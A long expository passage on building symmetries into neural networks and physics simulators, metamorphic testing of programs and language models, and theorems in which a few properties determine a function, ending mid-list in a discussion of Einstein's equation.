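Averaging over the group makes any network f equivariant, as Yarotsky (2018) explains in *Universal approximations of invariant maps by neural networks*. If the group has |G| members, the averaged network is

F(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹ f(gx)

where the sum runs over every g in G. Each term transforms the input, runs the network, and undoes the transformation on the output. To see why this works, put kx in place of x and write g′ for gk. Then g⁻¹ equals k g′⁻¹, and the whole sum becomes k F(x).

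Averaging over the four quarter turns of an image takes four runs. Averaging over every order of ten payments takes 3,628,800 runs per applicant, so the lender would do better to restrict the network itself. It can apply the same small network φ to each payment and add up the results:

f(i, d, p) = h(i, d, φ(p₁) + … + φ(p₁₀))

The order of the payments can't affect a sum, and φ runs only ten times. This method is called weight sharing because every payment passes through the same weights.

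Weight sharing also follows directly from a symmetry. Suppose n sensors stand evenly spaced around a circular pipe, and a linear layer turns their readings x₁, …, xₙ into n outputs:

yₘ = Σ Wₘₖ xₖ

The table W has n² free numbers. If moving every reading one place around the circle must move every output one place too, then the entry in row m + 1, column k + 1 must equal the entry in row m, column k. Each entry therefore depends only on how many places k is past m around the circle. For three sensors, the rows of W are (a, b, c), (c, a, b) and (b, c, a). Only n free numbers remain, so with 1,000 sensors the layer has 1,000 weights instead of a million.

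This operation is a convolution, the basis of many image classifiers. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) proves that a linear layer has this symmetry if and only if it is a convolution.

Small details can break a built-in symmetry. Suppose a layer keeps every second pixel in a row. From a row of five, it keeps pixels 1, 3 and 5, whether or not the row is mirrored first. From a row of six, it also keeps pixels 1, 3 and 5, but if the row is mirrored first, it keeps pixels 6, 4 and 2 instead. Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, found that one extra pixel can be enough to make common image networks only approximately equivariant. These networks did significantly worse than exactly equivariant ones on symmetries missing from their training data.

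### What a symmetric network can still compute

Yarotsky proves that averaging can build in a symmetry without excluding the right function. For groups such as rotations and reorderings, averaged networks can approximate every continuous equivariant function on a closed, bounded region to any accuracy. The proof starts with an ordinary network that is within ε of the target throughout the region and all its transformed copies. Since the target has the symmetry, each term of the average is also within ε of it, and so is the average.

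Other equivariant designs are less capable. *On Universality of Deep Equivariant Networks* (2025) summarises results for graph neural networks, which process points and the links between them. A common type can distinguish two graphs only if the Weisfeiler–Leman test can. Given only the links, such a network cannot tell one ring of six points from two rings of three.

Yarotsky's theorem covers wrong functions as well as right ones, provided they have the symmetry. A network that predicts zero force on every atom is perfectly equivariant. The Lennard-Jones formula, a simple textbook description of how two atoms attract and repel each other, is a more realistic example. In *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) tested the formula and 64 networks that predict the energies of groups of atoms and the forces on them. They checked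 for 14 properties that the exact energy function must have, including several symmetries. The formula scored 0.99 out of 1 and the best network 0.95, although the formula describes real materials poorly.

### How much data does a symmetry save?

A network with a built-in symmetry doesn't need examples to learn that symmetry. In *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023) study a method that predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples. They prove that invariance under a finite group in effect multiplies the number of training examples by the size of the group. A square image has eight versions under quarter turns and reflections, so a thousand labelled images could be as useful as eight thousand. According to *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021), the gain approaches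 the full factor only as the sample grows.

Such theorems nearly always assume that an input and its transformed versions are equally likely, as *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) points out. People usually photograph houses upright, so a classifier of ordinary photographs may gain little from recognising upside-down houses.

Training methods also affect the saving. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues trained transformers to predict how solid objects move and collide. When distinct examples were scarce, a transformer with rotations, reflections and shifts built in did far better than an ordinary one. The gap closed when they trained the ordinary transformer on randomly transformed copies of the examples (data augmentation) for thousands of passes through the data.

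### Numerical schemes that preserve energy

Numerical analysts also build structure into their methods. Take a weight on a spring with position x and velocity v, in units where

x′ = v and v′ = −x

Its energy E = (x² + v²)/2 never changes. The simplest scheme, explicit Euler, takes time steps of length h, replacing x with x + hv and v with v − hx. When we square the new values and add them, the cross terms cancel, which leaves

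new E = (1 + h²) E

With h = 0.1, the energy grows by 1% per step. After 100 steps, less than two full swings, it is 2.7 times its starting value. After 1,000 steps it is about 21,000 times that value.

The leapfrog scheme, also known as velocity Verlet, splits the change in velocity into two halves:

1. Replace v with v − (h/2)x.
2. Replace x with x + hv.
3. Replace v with v − (h/2)x, using the new x.

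This scheme keeps the quantity v² + (1 − h²/4)x² exactly constant. So if the weight starts at rest at x = 1 and h = 0.1, the true energy always stays between 99.75% and 100% of its starting value. Leapfrog is a symplectic scheme, meaning it preserves a geometric property of the exact motion, which for the spring is area in the plane of x and v.

A simulation can keep the energy nearly constant and still get the motion wrong. The leapfrog weight swings about 0.04% too fast, so after about 1,200 swings it is at the opposite end from the real one. Smaller steps reduce this error because leapfrog approximates a known equation. Leapfrog would keep the energy just as steady for a spring twice as stiff, so checking only the energy would not show which spring was the right one. The equation specifies the stiffness. An equivariant network has the structure but not the equation, so it depends on its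 training examples for such details.

### Forces without an energy

Chemists simulate moving atoms with networks that replace slow quantum calculations. Most of these networks predict an energy V from the atoms' positions, and obtain the force on atom j from the slope of V:

Fⱼ = −∂V/∂rⱼ

Atoms that return to their starting positions then cannot have gained or lost energy on the way, however poor the network's predictions are. Some newer networks predict the forces directly, which makes them two to three times as fast but removes the guarantee.

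Rotation symmetry can't replace it. Consider this force on a particle in a plane:

F(x, y) = (−x − 0.01y, −y + 0.01x)

The formula is equivariant under every rotation of the plane, but a particle going anticlockwise around a circle of radius 1 gains 0.063 units of energy each lap.

*The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024) compared a network that predicts forces directly with one that derives them from an energy, testing both on liquid water. The direct network's average force error was 24.8 millielectronvolts per ångström, against 19.4 for the energy-based network. The direct network had nearly learned to conserve energy. When forces come from an energy, the matrix of their derivatives is symmetric, and the part of the direct network's matrix that broke this symmetry was only 0.4% as large as the whole.

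That small violation still ruined the simulation. In a run at constant energy, the water heated by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second). At that rate, a one-nanosecond run would add 7,000 degrees. ORB-v2, a general-purpose network that predicts forces directly and was not trained on the same water data, heated the water about ten times as fast.

A thermostat, a routine that corrects the atoms' speeds, can hold the average temperature steady. But one strong enough to keep it within 0.1 degrees slowed the diffusion of the molecules by a factor of about five. With ORB-v2, a gentler kind that adjusts all the speeds together left the overall temperature only one degree off, but the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold.

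To fix this, the researchers train one network to predict both kinds of force. The simulation uses the direct forces at most steps and corrects them every eighth step with forces derived from the energy. This simulation ran about 20% slower than one using direct forces alone, and its results were almost indistinguishable from those of the fully energy-conserving network.

Building in rotation symmetry and an energy doesn't guarantee a stable simulation. Hänseroth and Dreßler took MACE-MP-0, which has both, and trained it further in three ways on 572 examples of molybdenum disulfide. The version in which every weight could change had the lowest force error on new examples of the same material, and it kept its built-in properties to the limits of computer arithmetic. But when it was used to simulate a related sulfur crystal at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the crystal heated to nearly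 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps and the simulation broke down at step 140. The original network and the other two versions completed all 10,000 steps. Training on a narrow set of examples had made the energy function less accurate where neither the examples nor the symmetries constrained it.

### Should large networks learn symmetry instead?

Some developers have stopped building rotational symmetry into their models. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, had strict symmetry constraints, which AlphaFold 3 replaced with data augmentation. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) lists several other scientific models where developers made the same change, mainly because augmentation is simpler and needs less computation for similar performance.

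Experiments disagree on whether this is wise. Brehmer and colleagues found that the equivariant transformer's error was about half the ordinary one's at every compute budget they tested, over a thousandfold range. However, they measured compute by counting theoretical operations, and two of their models with equal counts could differ up to tenfold in actual training time.

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found that the advantage of building in symmetry grows with the amount of computation, C. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular structures and fitted a power law, C^(−γ), to the error.

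| Network | How it handles rotations | γ | Error left after ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | No built-in symmetry | 0.142 | 72% |
| EGNN | Equivariant vectors | 0.173 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | Invariant distances and angles | 0.255 | 56% |
| eSEN | Equivariant higher-order quantities | 0.403 | 40% |

Neither augmentation nor a training penalty for breaking the symmetry closed the gap. But symmetry may not be the whole cause, because the networks differ in other ways. GemNet-OC, for instance, combines information from four atoms at a time. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh note that rotations make up only three of the roughly 3n dimensions in the positions of n atoms, which seems too few to explain such a large effect. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in quantum chemistry, reports a steeper improvement even over a rotation-invariant network. Part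 of the gain therefore seems to come from carrying information about direction through the hidden layers. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the gain often disappears in comparisons that account for the extra parameters.

The best evidence for learning the symmetry comes from *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026). Its network, PET, has no built-in rotation symmetry. On a benchmark for finding stable crystals, a version with 730 million parameters scored 0.924, against 0.925 for eSEN. A smaller version had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven sets of molecules and lower force errors on five of them. It needed three times as many passes through the data, though probably about the same total computation. On the crystal benchmark, averaging PET's predictions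 over a grid of rotations made a significant difference to only one of the measures.

Even PET has some symmetries built in. Bigi and colleagues estimated how many transformed copies of each structure a network would need in order to learn each symmetry from examples:

| Symmetry | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Inversion (reversing all three directions) | 2 |
| Rotations | About 20,000 |
| Shifts within a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide | About 1,000,000 |
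| Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms | About 3 × 10³² |

Nearly all current networks of this kind therefore build in symmetry under shifts and reorderings, and the dispute is mostly about whether to build in rotation symmetry too. Energy conservation is harder to learn than rotation symmetry because there are no transformed copies to train on. Bigi and colleagues found that networks that predict forces directly often did worse in practice than energy-conserving ones, even when their test errors were as low. They recommend direct force prediction mainly early in training, or in combination with forces computed from an energy.

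Learned symmetry is only approximate. In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured how much a PET network's predictions varied as they rotated the input. This variation was typically 10% of the total error for energies and 31% for directly predicted forces, so perfect symmetry would not have made the predictions much more accurate. Hänseroth and Dreßler's tests are much stricter. In the table below, 1 means no measurable violation.

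| Network | Rotations | Mirror images | Forces match energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-MPA-0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| eSEN-30M-OAM | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| PET-OAM-XL | 0.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| ORB-v3 with direct forces | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

PET's score of zero for rotations does not imply a large error, because the scale counts a deviation of a few thousandths as a failure. The eSEN row shows that a guarantee covers only the transformations built into the network. eSEN has rotations built in but not reflections, so it can predict forces that slowly distort a crystal and break its mirror symmetry. Averaging the prediction over the crystal and its mirror image removes this error but doubles the computation.

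More seriously, learned symmetry may not hold for unfamiliar inputs. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that image networks were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less so on images from other sources. Built-in symmetry does not depend on the training data in this way.

Yet exact symmetry can be inconvenient even when it is correct. In one crystal form of titanium, symmetry makes the forces on all the atoms zero, but the arrangement is unstable at low temperatures. Bigi and colleagues explain that a search for a stable structure gets stuck there with an equivariant network, whereas PET's small errors push the atoms towards a more stable form. The equivariant network's forces are correct, but a user would have to displace the atoms slightly before starting the search.

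### When the data only roughly obey the symmetry

A network can also have a built-in symmetry that the task lacks. If the correct outputs for x and gx differ by Δ, an invariant function must be wrong by at least Δ/2 on one of them. For example, a digit classifier that is invariant under half turns has to give 6 and 9 the same label, however many examples it is trained on.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) reports an extreme case. The researchers trained networks to choose actions from images, and randomly mirrored the image at every step without changing which action was best. The equivariant network, which mirrored its action whenever the image was mirrored, learned almost nothing, while an ordinary convolutional network still learned a useful strategy.

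Milder violations are more common in practice. *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics* (2022) lets the network depart from the symmetry where the data require it. Such networks predicted simulated smoke and measurements of a real jet of fluid better than both strictly equivariant networks and networks with no built-in symmetry. Edixhoven and colleagues found that their accidentally inexact networks matched or beat exact ones when the symmetry of the data differed from that of the network.

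Developers can sometimes restore the exact symmetry by adding an input. Falling objects do not obey rotation symmetry, because gravity pulls them in one direction. Brehmer and colleagues restored the exact symmetry by giving their networks the direction of gravity as an input and rotating that direction along with the objects. This works only if the developers know what breaks the symmetry and can measure it.

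## Can relations between outputs replace correct answers?

Developers can build only a few properties into a network, but they can test for many more by running it on related inputs and comparing the outputs. Software engineers have tested ordinary programs this way since the 1990s and have measured how close these tests come to checking every output against the correct answer.

### The oracle problem

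An oracle is any means of telling whether a program's output for a given input is correct. The definition of the factorial is an oracle for Turing's routine, and a manufactured solution is one for a heat simulation. Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, pointed out that testers often have no usable oracle, which researchers call the oracle problem. Someone testing a route planner can easily check that every road on a proposed route exists, but to confirm that no other route is shorter, they would have to solve the whole problem again. The lender faces the oracle problem with every new applicant.

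A tester without an oracle can still run a program on random inputs and check whether it crashes, but many faults produce a plausible wrong answer instead.

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed using each test to construct further ones. A metamorphic relation is a required relation between a program's outputs on two or more related inputs. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, illustrate the idea with the sine function. Suppose a program returns −0.5365 for sin(12), and the tester doesn't know whether this is right. The sine function satisfies

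sin(x) = sin(π − x)

so the tester can also run the program on π − 12. If the two outputs differ by more than a rounding error, at least one of them is wrong.

Unlabelled robustness, monotonicity and invariance all have this form too, but a metamorphic test checks them only on the inputs that the tester runs.

### A faulty route planner

Chen and colleagues give the example of a program that finds the shortest distance between two towns in a network. Starting from one town, it repeatedly visits the nearest unvisited town and calculates the distances to the remaining towns through that one. It should keep the smaller of the old and new distances, but a faulty version always keeps the new one.

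Suppose two-way roads join three towns, A, B and C. The road from A to B is 1 km long, B to C is 5 km, and A to C is 3 km. For a trip from A to C, the faulty program first records 3 km for the direct road, then visits B and replaces the 3 with 1 + 5 = 6. For the return trip, it visits A first and reports 3 km. Reversing a trip on two-way roads cannot change the length of the shortest route, so the tester knows the program is faulty without knowing which answer is right.

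The other two pairs of towns don't reveal the fault because the program correctly returns 1 km in both directions between A and B, and 4 km in both directions between B and C. A program can also pass if it is wrong by the same amount in both directions.

### Comparing relations with an oracle

In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (2014), Liu, Kuo and colleagues measured how many faults relations expose. They used a tool to create 4,733 faulty versions of five Java programs, which ranged from 153 to 929 lines. Each version contained one small edit, such as a changed arithmetic operator or comparison sign.

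The testers were computing students from four universities who had no practical testing experience. After three hours of training, each worked alone on one or two programs and had 90 minutes per program to write down as many relations as possible. The researchers discarded 11 incorrect relations and kept 99.

These relations exposed three real faults in two of the original programs, and the researchers corrected them before planting any of their own. In the matrix multiplication program, for instance, one line set the wrong entry of an array, and 17 of the 22 relations revealed the error.

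They then tested every faulty version in three ways, with up to 1,000 runs each time. The first method counted only crashes. The second compared each output with that of the corrected original, which served as the oracle. The third used the relations as well as crashes. If the three methods exposed C, O and R faulty versions respectively, the score for the relations is

(R − C) / (O − C)

A score of 0 means the relations exposed no more faults than crashes alone, and a score of 1 means they exposed as many as the oracle. For example, if crashes expose 40 faults, the relations 94 and the oracle 100, the score is (94 − 40)/(100 − 40) = 0.9.

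| Program | Faulty versions | Relations | Score with all relations | Average number of relations for a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours of a point | 698 | 16 | 0.96 | 5 |
| Simplifying an automaton | 1,660 | 16 | 1.03 | 4 |
| Packing several knapsacks | 1,905 | 27 | 1.02 | 4 |
| Multiplying sparse matrices | 212 | 22 | 1.18 | 3 |
| Covering a collection with sets | 258 | 18 | 1.00 | 6 |

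Of the 99 relations, 19 scored at least 0.9 on their own and 14 scored below 0.1. Sets generally did better when their relations concerned different aspects of a program. Four experienced testers sorted the relations into groups of similar ones, and choosing relations from different groups usually exposed more faults than choosing at random.

The scores can exceed 1 because the two methods used different inputs. The oracle checked 1,000 random inputs. With 22 relations that each need one extra run per random input, only 43 of the 1,000 runs would use random inputs, and almost all the rest would use inputs constructed from those 43. Some of the constructed inputs evidently triggered faults that the random ones missed. When a correct relation fails, at least one output is wrong, and an oracle that checked the same outputs would detect the error, so a score above 1 does not mean that relations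 judge outputs better than an oracle.

### What planted faults leave out

Liu and colleagues explain their result with the "competent programmer hypothesis", which assumes that a faulty program is close to a correct one. Suppose the correct function is a polynomial and the faulty program computes a slightly different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree at most n can agree at no more than n inputs, so comparing them at a few random inputs will almost certainly reveal the difference. They argue by analogy that a few varied relations should almost certainly reveal a fault.

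The analogy is weak because each comparison in the polynomial argument uses a correct value, which a relation does not supply. Suppose the correct function is x² and the relation is f(−x) = f(x). A program that returns 3x² satisfies the relation at every input, so testing the relation on more inputs would never expose the fault.

Adding relations doesn't necessarily solve this. A tester of a sine program might check all of the following:

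- f(π − x) = f(x)
- f(−x) = −f(x)
- f(x + 2π) = f(x)
- f(x)² + f(π/2 − x)² = 1

The second and fourth relations together exclude every constant function. But a program that returns sin(5x) satisfies all four for every x and gives the correct values at 0 and π/2. At π/4 it returns −0.707 instead of 0.707. Requiring the function to rise between 0 and π/2 would exclude sin(5x), but some other wrong functions would still satisfy all the requirements. Some stronger sets of equations determine a function exactly.

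The planted faults in the 2014 study were small edits to otherwise correct programs. Such an edit often affects two related inputs differently, which breaks the expected relation between their outputs. A trained network has no correct original, and its errors can affect related inputs in the same way, so the relation still holds. For instance, a tester would probably have needed a relation about asthma to expose the pneumonia model's error about it.

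The students also had precise descriptions of what each program should do, and the researchers chose tasks that computing students already understood. A lender's staff would have to write relations for a score that nobody can define. The study is therefore good evidence that relations can replace an oracle when testers know the specification and the code is nearly right, but it provides little evidence about how many errors relations would expose in a network.

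### How many relations are enough?

*Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how thorough a set of metamorphic tests is. The tester divides the program into parts, such as its statements, and chooses a number k. A part counts as fully tested if some input that reaches it is used in at least k relations that compare outputs in different ways. If the best input for that part is used in only j < k such relations, the part scores j/k. The overall score is the average over all parts.

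They tested the measure on seven programs with 3,229 planted faults. The largest program has about 10,000 lines. A systematic method gave them between 142 and 25,168 relations per program. Test sets with higher scores exposed more faults, but the improvement levelled off quickly. A k of 2 did about as well as using every available relation when inputs were chosen in the most thorough way, and a k of 3 was enough for the four less thorough ways.

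These numbers agree with the three to six relations in the earlier study, but the faults are again single edits, and detection is again limited to the faults that the available relations can expose together. Fu and colleagues say that nobody can collect all the necessary properties of a program, so a tester cannot calculate what share of them a set of relations covers.

The measure also depends on dividing the program into parts that different inputs reach. A typical image classifier performs the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single image reaches every statement. To use the measure on a network, one would have to divide its behaviour in another way.

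Relations can still reveal faults that years of other testing have missed. One of the seven programs, print_tokens2, splits text into words, numbers and quoted strings. It should treat text as a quoted string only if it ends with a closing quotation mark, but the code never checked for one. Fu and colleagues found this fault with a relation that deletes the closing mark and everything after it. The fault had gone unnoticed for more than a decade, even though many researchers had used the program to test their methods.

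### Relations that hold only approximately

Relations suit scientific software because many follow from mathematics. For instance, swapping two equations in a linear system does not change its solution. Chen and colleagues suggest this as a test for linear solvers, because the swap may make a faulty program start from a different equation and return a different answer. According to Liu and colleagues, metamorphic testing has exposed real faults in a bioinformatics program, two C compilers and a wireless metering system. Physical laws provide further relations, including some for learned weather models.

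Even these relations need some tolerance. A computer rounds π, so a correct sine program may return slightly different values for x and π − x. Numerical analysts can usually calculate how large such differences should be, so a tester can treat anything much larger as a fault.

No such calculation is available for most perception models. *Metamorphic Relation Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists self-driving cars among the systems in which metamorphic testing has exposed real faults. A tester might add artificial rain to a camera image and require the steering angle to stay the same. An exact match would be too strict, because small differences in steering are harmless. A tolerance of half a degree might still cause many false alarms, while a tolerance of ten degrees could allow the car to leave its lane. Heavy rain may also hide the edge of the road, which could change the correct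 response. The tester therefore has to choose a tolerance and a limit on the rain, much as someone specifying robustness has to choose a radius.

When a test fails, the tester has to decide whether the program or the relation is wrong. In *Bug or not Bug?*, Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023) tried to make this easier by searching the test records for patterns in the inputs that break a relation. They tested the method on a simple calculator, using random whole numbers from 0 to 9. One relation required that multiplying both inputs by a constant greater than 1 increase their sum. It failed in 1% of tests, always because both inputs were zero, so the relation needed an exception.

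Once a tester has looked for obvious faults, their method assumes that a relation that fails every time does not apply to the function. This is reasonable for a calculator, because anyone can work out the correct answers. With a network, a fault that affects every input would also make the relation fail every time, and the tester might wrongly discard the relation. Excusing the collision-avoidance networks that failed property 2 carried the same risk.

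### Language models

In language tasks, both the inputs and the relations are ambiguous. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from earlier papers and applied 36 of them to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating the sentiment of a text, and identifying how two things in a text are related. In one test, paraphrasing the input changed GPT-4's answer about whether a statement followed from a description.

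The outputs violated the relations in 18% of about 560,000 tests. The rate was highest, at 80%, for a relation that swaps two things with a one-way connection and requires the model to reverse its answer. For example, if the text originally describes X as Y's parent, the model should call X the child after the swap.

Cho and colleagues examined 937 violations by hand and found that only about 60% were real errors. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software for these experiments, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. One relation requires the answer to change when words are replaced with their opposites. But changing "tall" to "short" in a passage about a man should not alter the answer to a question about where he lived, so a correct model would violate that relation.

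Comparing the answers also introduces errors. For free-form text, the researchers used a small network to score how similar two answers are, with thresholds set to catch 75% of the real violations in a preliminary sample and let the other quarter pass as acceptable. The three language models are now well out of date, so the 18% figure doesn't describe current ones. The false alarms are more likely to persist, because Cho and colleagues attribute most of them to the ambiguity of language and found similar rates in older language software.

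Cho and colleagues also compared the relations with human-written labels. They report that the labels exposed more faults overall, but that the relations identified 11% of failures that the labels had missed. A label covers only the original text, and a model may answer that correctly but get a reworded version wrong. But a model that gives the same wrong answer to both versions passes the metamorphic test.

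Most of the 191 relations require two outputs to be either the same or different. A sentiment classifier that calls every positive review negative and every negative review positive satisfies every such relation that a perfect classifier satisfies. Detecting its error requires either a relation with a direction, for instance that adding praise makes the rating more positive, or a single labelled review.

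Even a real violation may be hard to fix. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains that a failed test of ordinary software leads a developer to a particular place in the code, whereas the cause of a language model's error may be spread across billions of parameters.

### Relations written by language models

Writing relations takes time and knowledge, so researchers have tried to automate it. Li and colleagues describe early work that used the code structure of 48 scientific functions, such as averages, to predict which relations from a fixed list each function would satisfy. The predicted relations exposed most of the faults planted in those functions. In a later study, GPT-3.5 wrote relations for the parking module of a self-driving car. Their quality varied, and people had to check which ones were correct.

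In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale for fuzzing, which feeds a software library huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Of 1,068 existing fuzzing programs, 81% did not check whether the library's results were correct. The researchers asked three language models to write relations for ten widely used libraries, and then to write fuzzing programs that checked those relations.

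The models produced 3,475 relations, and people judged 77% of them applicable. About half of the 12,351 resulting programs were usable. The researchers rejected the rest, mostly because those programs reported too many failures. DeepSeek-V3.2, the newest of the three models, had the highest share of applicable relations (83%), so later models would probably do better.

In three-hour runs, the original fuzzing programs produced two distinct failures and the usable programs produced 1,528, of which 62 were memory errors and 1,466 were failed checks. A failed check isn't necessarily a fault in the library. For example, one relation for YAML, a text format for storing data, required that adding spaces, tabs and blank lines to the end of a file leave the result unchanged. The program reported 141 failures of this check, all false alarms, because trailing spaces are part of the content in some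 YAML files.

Qian and colleagues then gave ChatGPT the cause of the error and an example, and asked it to correct the program. The new version avoided that kind of input but reported 162 failures, and false alarms persisted on other inputs. The researchers had found the original mistake by checking the official YAML specification, but most learned models have no such specification.

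## When do a few properties determine a function or a law?

A program that returned sin(5x) satisfied all four relations in the test of a sine program, although it was wrong at most inputs. Some other short lists of properties are satisfied by only one function, or determine a physical law up to two unknown constants. These results are the best evidence that partial specifications can together form a complete one, and their proofs show which assumptions they depend on.

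### The factorial between whole numbers

The gamma function, Γ(x), extends the factorial to numbers such as 2.5. At a whole number n it equals (n − 1)!. In 1922 the Danish mathematicians Harald Bohr and Johannes Mollerup published a theorem that Γ is the only positive function on the numbers x > 0 with these properties:

- f(1) = 1
- f(x + 1) = x f(x) for every x
- log f is convex, meaning that the slope of its graph never decreases

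The first two properties determine f at the whole numbers, since f(2) = 1 × f(1) = 1, f(3) = 2 × f(2) = 2, and so on. They leave the values in between almost free. Anyone can draw a positive curve from x = 1 to x = 2 that has height 1 at both ends, and the second property then extends it to every other x. One family of such functions is

f(x) = Γ(x) [1 + a sin(2πx)]

for any a between −1 and 1. The bracket repeats itself every time x grows by 1, and it equals 1 at whole numbers. With a = 0.5, the function returns every factorial correctly, but f(1.25) is 1.36 instead of 0.91.

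Convexity removes all of these alternatives. Take x between 0 and 1 and a whole number n of at least 2. Because f(n) = (n − 1) f(n − 1), the graph of log f has an average slope of log(n − 1) from n − 1 to n, and likewise log n from n to n + 1. The slope from n to n + x must lie between the two:

log(n − 1) ≤ [log f(n + x) − log f(n)] / x ≤ log n

The second property makes f(n + x) equal to f(x) times x(x + 1)…(x + n − 1), so these inequalities also give bounds on f(x). The upper bound is (n/(n − 1))ˣ times the lower one. For x = 0.5 and n = 10, f(x) must lie between 1.703 and 1.795. As n grows, both bounds for x = 0.5 approach √π, or about 1.772.

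Monotonicity would not have been enough to determine Γ. With a = 0.001, the wavy function also rises from x = 2 onwards. Its logarithm stops being convex only at x of about 26. The graph of log Γ becomes straighter as x grows while the waves keep their size, so the waves eventually make parts of the curve concave. Someone who checked convexity only up to x = 20 would accept this function, but its values would be wrong by at most 0.1%. The proof needs convexity at arbitrarily large x to determine f(0.5) exactly.

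### Testing whether a program is linear

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found a case in which random checks are enough. Their test concerns functions that take a string of n bits and return 0 or 1. Strings are added bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. A function is linear if

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y

*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell and Tan, 2012) explains why so few functions are linear. Every n-bit string is a sum of strings that contain a single 1, so a linear function's values on those n strings determine all its other values. For 20 bits there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ yes-or-no functions, but only 2²⁰, or about a million, are linear.

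The test chooses x and y at random, runs the program on x, y and x + y, and checks the equation. The equation is a metamorphic relation, but unlike the relations for sine, it comes with a guarantee. If the program differs from the nearest linear function on a share d of all inputs, each check fails with probability at least d.

O'Donnell and Tan give a short proof, due to Bellare and colleagues. For each linear function L, let c be the share of inputs on which f agrees with L minus the share on which it disagrees. Two facts follow from expanding f in terms of the linear functions:

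1. The squares of all the c's add up to 1.
2. A random check passes with probability ½ + ½ × (the sum of the cubes of all the c's).

The sum of the cubes is at most the largest c times the sum of the squares, and so is at most the largest c. The nearest linear function has the largest c, which equals 1 − 2d. The chance of passing is therefore at most ½ + ½(1 − 2d) = 1 − d.

Conversely, a nearly linear program rarely fails. If a program differs from a linear function on 1% of inputs, it fails at most 3% of the checks, because each of the three runs uses an input that is random when taken alone. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) states the result in both directions.

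### From random checks to a corrected program

Passing these checks does not show that a program computes the intended function. A program that always returns 0 is linear and passes every time. But if the intended function is itself linear, a tester needs only a few correct answers to identify it. For a 20-bit program, the procedure could be:

1. Run 300 random checks. If the program differs from every linear function on more than 1% of inputs, the chance that all 300 pass is below 5%.
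2. For each of the 20 strings x that contain a single 1, choose a random y and calculate f(y) + f(x + y). Do this 11 times and take the more common answer.
3. Compare the 20 results with the correct answers.

If everything matches, the tester can be about 95% confident that the program is right on at least 99% of the million or so inputs, after looking up only 20 correct answers.

The second step also corrects the program's errors. If the program differs from a linear function on at most 1% of inputs, f(y) + f(x + y) equals that function's value at x with probability at least 98%. This holds even if the program is wrong at x, because y and x + y are each random. The majority answer over 11 random choices of y is wrong less than once in ten million.

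*A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) summarises how Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld applied the idea to programs for numerical problems. A tester estimates how often the program is wrong, and a corrector calculates reliable answers from the program's answers on random inputs. The user chooses the confidence level for both.

The guarantee depends on how the tester draws the inputs. If each bit of x and y is 1 with probability 0.1, each bit of x + y is 1 with probability 0.18, so the input to the third run has a different distribution from the inputs to the first two. *Biased Linearity Testing in the 1% Regime* (2025) studies linearity under such uneven distributions. *Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on R^n* (2019) studies functions of real numbers drawn from an unknown distribution, which is closer to the case of a neural network.

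Rounding errors in real-number programs have little effect on a test of linearity. Donald Hyers proved in 1941 that if f(x + y) never differs from f(x) + f(y) by more than δ, then some exactly additive function never differs from f by more than δ. Kiwi, Magniez and Santha use results of this type in *Approximate Testing with Relative Error* to test programs whose permitted error grows with the size of the input, as it does when only the leading digits of a calculation are reliable.

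### Einstein's equation from a list of requirements

In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, matter curves space and time. The metric is a set of ten numbers at each point from which one can calculate distances and durations. Einstein's equation relates the metric's curvature to the stress-energy tensor T, which describes the density and flow of energy and momentum. (A tensor is an array of numbers that changes with the choice of coordinates in a fixed way, so an equation between tensors holds in all coordinates if it holds in one.)

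Suppose someone knows T but not what belongs on the other side of the equation. In *The Einstein Tensor and Its Generalizations*, Lovelock (1971) listed every tensor that meets the following requirements:

- It depends only on the metric and the metric's first and second derivatives.
- It is symmetric, as T is.
- Its divergence is zero, which matches the local conservation of energy and momentum.

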